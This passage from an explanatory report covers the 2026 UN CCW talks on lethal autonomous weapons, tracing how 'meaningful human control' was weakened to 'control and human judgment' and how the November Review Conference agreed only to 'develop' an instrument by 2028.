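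By the final session, the phrase under discussion was "control and human judgment". In this new order, "human" described only the judgment, so a state could argue that software might provide the control. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the group on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty strongly recommended linking the word "human" to both. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event that day with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title.

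### The final session

On 3 September the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session, he had removed a paragraph because some delegations objected that "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken existing duties. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which covered manufacturing and other matters. Switzerland called the remaining text the minimum basis for moving forward, and Brazil said any further dilution would be untenable.

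The group diluted it further anyway. It adopted the report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, although the official date is 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what disappeared at the insistence of Russia, the United States and certain other states:

- references to design and development
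- the reference to ethical considerations
- references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability
- international law beyond the laws of war

These cuts remove much of what Roff and Moyes meant by control over technology. A duty that covers only use also puts more of the burden on crews, who can't correct a badly designed weapon during an attack. Even so, Human Rights Watch credits the text with affirming that compliance with the law requires human control and judgment. The chair later said the safety measures are still based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects.

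Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgment. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said the text's references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Since the text is non-binding and Türkiye joined the consensus on that understanding, other states will struggle to hold Türkiye to a stricter reading.

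The chair also explained that the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon to depend on what a system can do. The group rejected wording based on a system's purpose or main function. A drone whose crew approves every target could therefore fall under the description if it could also attack alone, which is the result Britain objected to in 2024. A system that falls under the description isn't automatically banned, and the drone's crew would find it fairly easy to show human judgment.

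The text also distinguishes a specific group of targets, such as a formation the attackers identified themselves, from a category within which the weapon selects what to attack. This closely matches the American definition of a specific target group, and Tan's scattered tanks are just as hard to classify under it.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The next decision was whether to negotiate a treaty, and support for doing so had grown quickly. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) counted 42 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft in September 2025. Varella put the number at over 70 in March 2026, and Human Rights Watch counted 76 that September, 70 of them among the CCW's 128 parties. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority of its parties wasn't enough to open negotiations.

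The states' positions appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting held the week after the report's adoption. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and warned that more discussion would settle nothing. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form the control takes. Britain and China welcomed the report and spoke of a new mandate without committing to a binding treaty.

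Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama then formally proposed treaty negotiations, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Russia's procedural objections also forced several formal meetings to be cancelled during the week.

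The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to draw up an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol to the CCW. The conference president, Julien Thöni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the parties settled on "develop" because some delegations had refused to accept "negotiate".

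Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiating an instrument. More states backed that call than supported binding rules in Geneva, partly because an "instrument" need not be binding.

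The outcome is better than another mandate merely to talk, since the group now has to produce something. But the September cuts show that, under consensus, a state that dislikes a phrase such as "human control" can insist on a weaker one, and the same states will take part in the talks until 2028. Supporters of a strict standard could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, though Russia has said that taking the issue to another forum would be counterproductive. The mine treaty also suggests that this route has limits. The United States and Russia never joined, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.
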